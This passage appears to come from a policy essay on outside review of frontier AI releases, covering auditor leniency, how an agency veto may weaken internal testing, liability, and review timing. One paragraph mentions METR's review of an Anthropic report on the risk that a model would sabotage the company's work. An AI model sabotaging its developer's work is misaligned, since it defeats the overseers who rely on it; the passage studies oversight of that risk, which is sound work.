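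Reviewers can also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. If five auditors miss 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of hazards, random assignment gives an average miss rate of 30%, but a developer that picks the most lenient auditor gets 50%. To prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors, Anthropic proposes evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Pooled fees paid through the agency would fit this proposal better than a contract that the developer can decline to renew.

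An outside veto could also weaken internal reviews because, as discussed earlier, reviewers may search less thoroughly when they know others are searching. Suppose the alignment reviewer finds 70% of hazards in their field and an agency finds half of the rest, so 15% get through. If the company cuts its own testing until the internal reviewer finds only 40%, then 30% get through, the same as with the original testing and no agency. With a smaller cut, the agency still reduces the share of hazards missed.

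Companies would have less reason to cut their internal safety reviews if they remained liable for harm after an official approval. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. An agency could also require a company's internal findings before starting its own tests, then publish how many serious hazards the company had missed.

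### Review after internal approval or alongside it

Outside review after internal approval lets everyone examine the finished candidate. The outsider can also see whether the company would have released a dangerous model, which helps it decide how closely to watch the company next time. But this order adds delay, and the review comes when the company has already promised customers a date. If the coding agent's internal reviews take ten days in parallel and the outsider needs another ten, the launch takes 20 days instead of ten. A late repair could also invalidate the three internal approvals. At the earlier rate of 20% each, the chance of losing at least one is 49%.

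An outsider who works alongside the internal reviewers can ask for a new test while there is time to run it. METR (2025) took this approach when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. The revisions probably improved the report, but they also make the reviewer's independence harder to judge, because readers see a conclusion that the two sides have discussed. METR dealt with this partly by describing the process in an appendix.

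For the coding agent, the outside reviewer could start at the same time as the internal reviewers but run separate tests and file written findings before seeing their verdicts. The developer would then freeze the candidate, and the outside reviewer would have a guaranteed few days with that version before deciding whether to stop its release. Most of the two reviews would run at the same time, and the power to stop a release would still apply to the version customers get.

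An outside reviewer with a veto also needs enough staff to answer on time. A backlog would block safe and dangerous models alike if launches must wait for the agency's response, or let both through if silence counts as approval. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Without something like that increase, release decisions could depend on the agency's backlog even if it had a legal veto.
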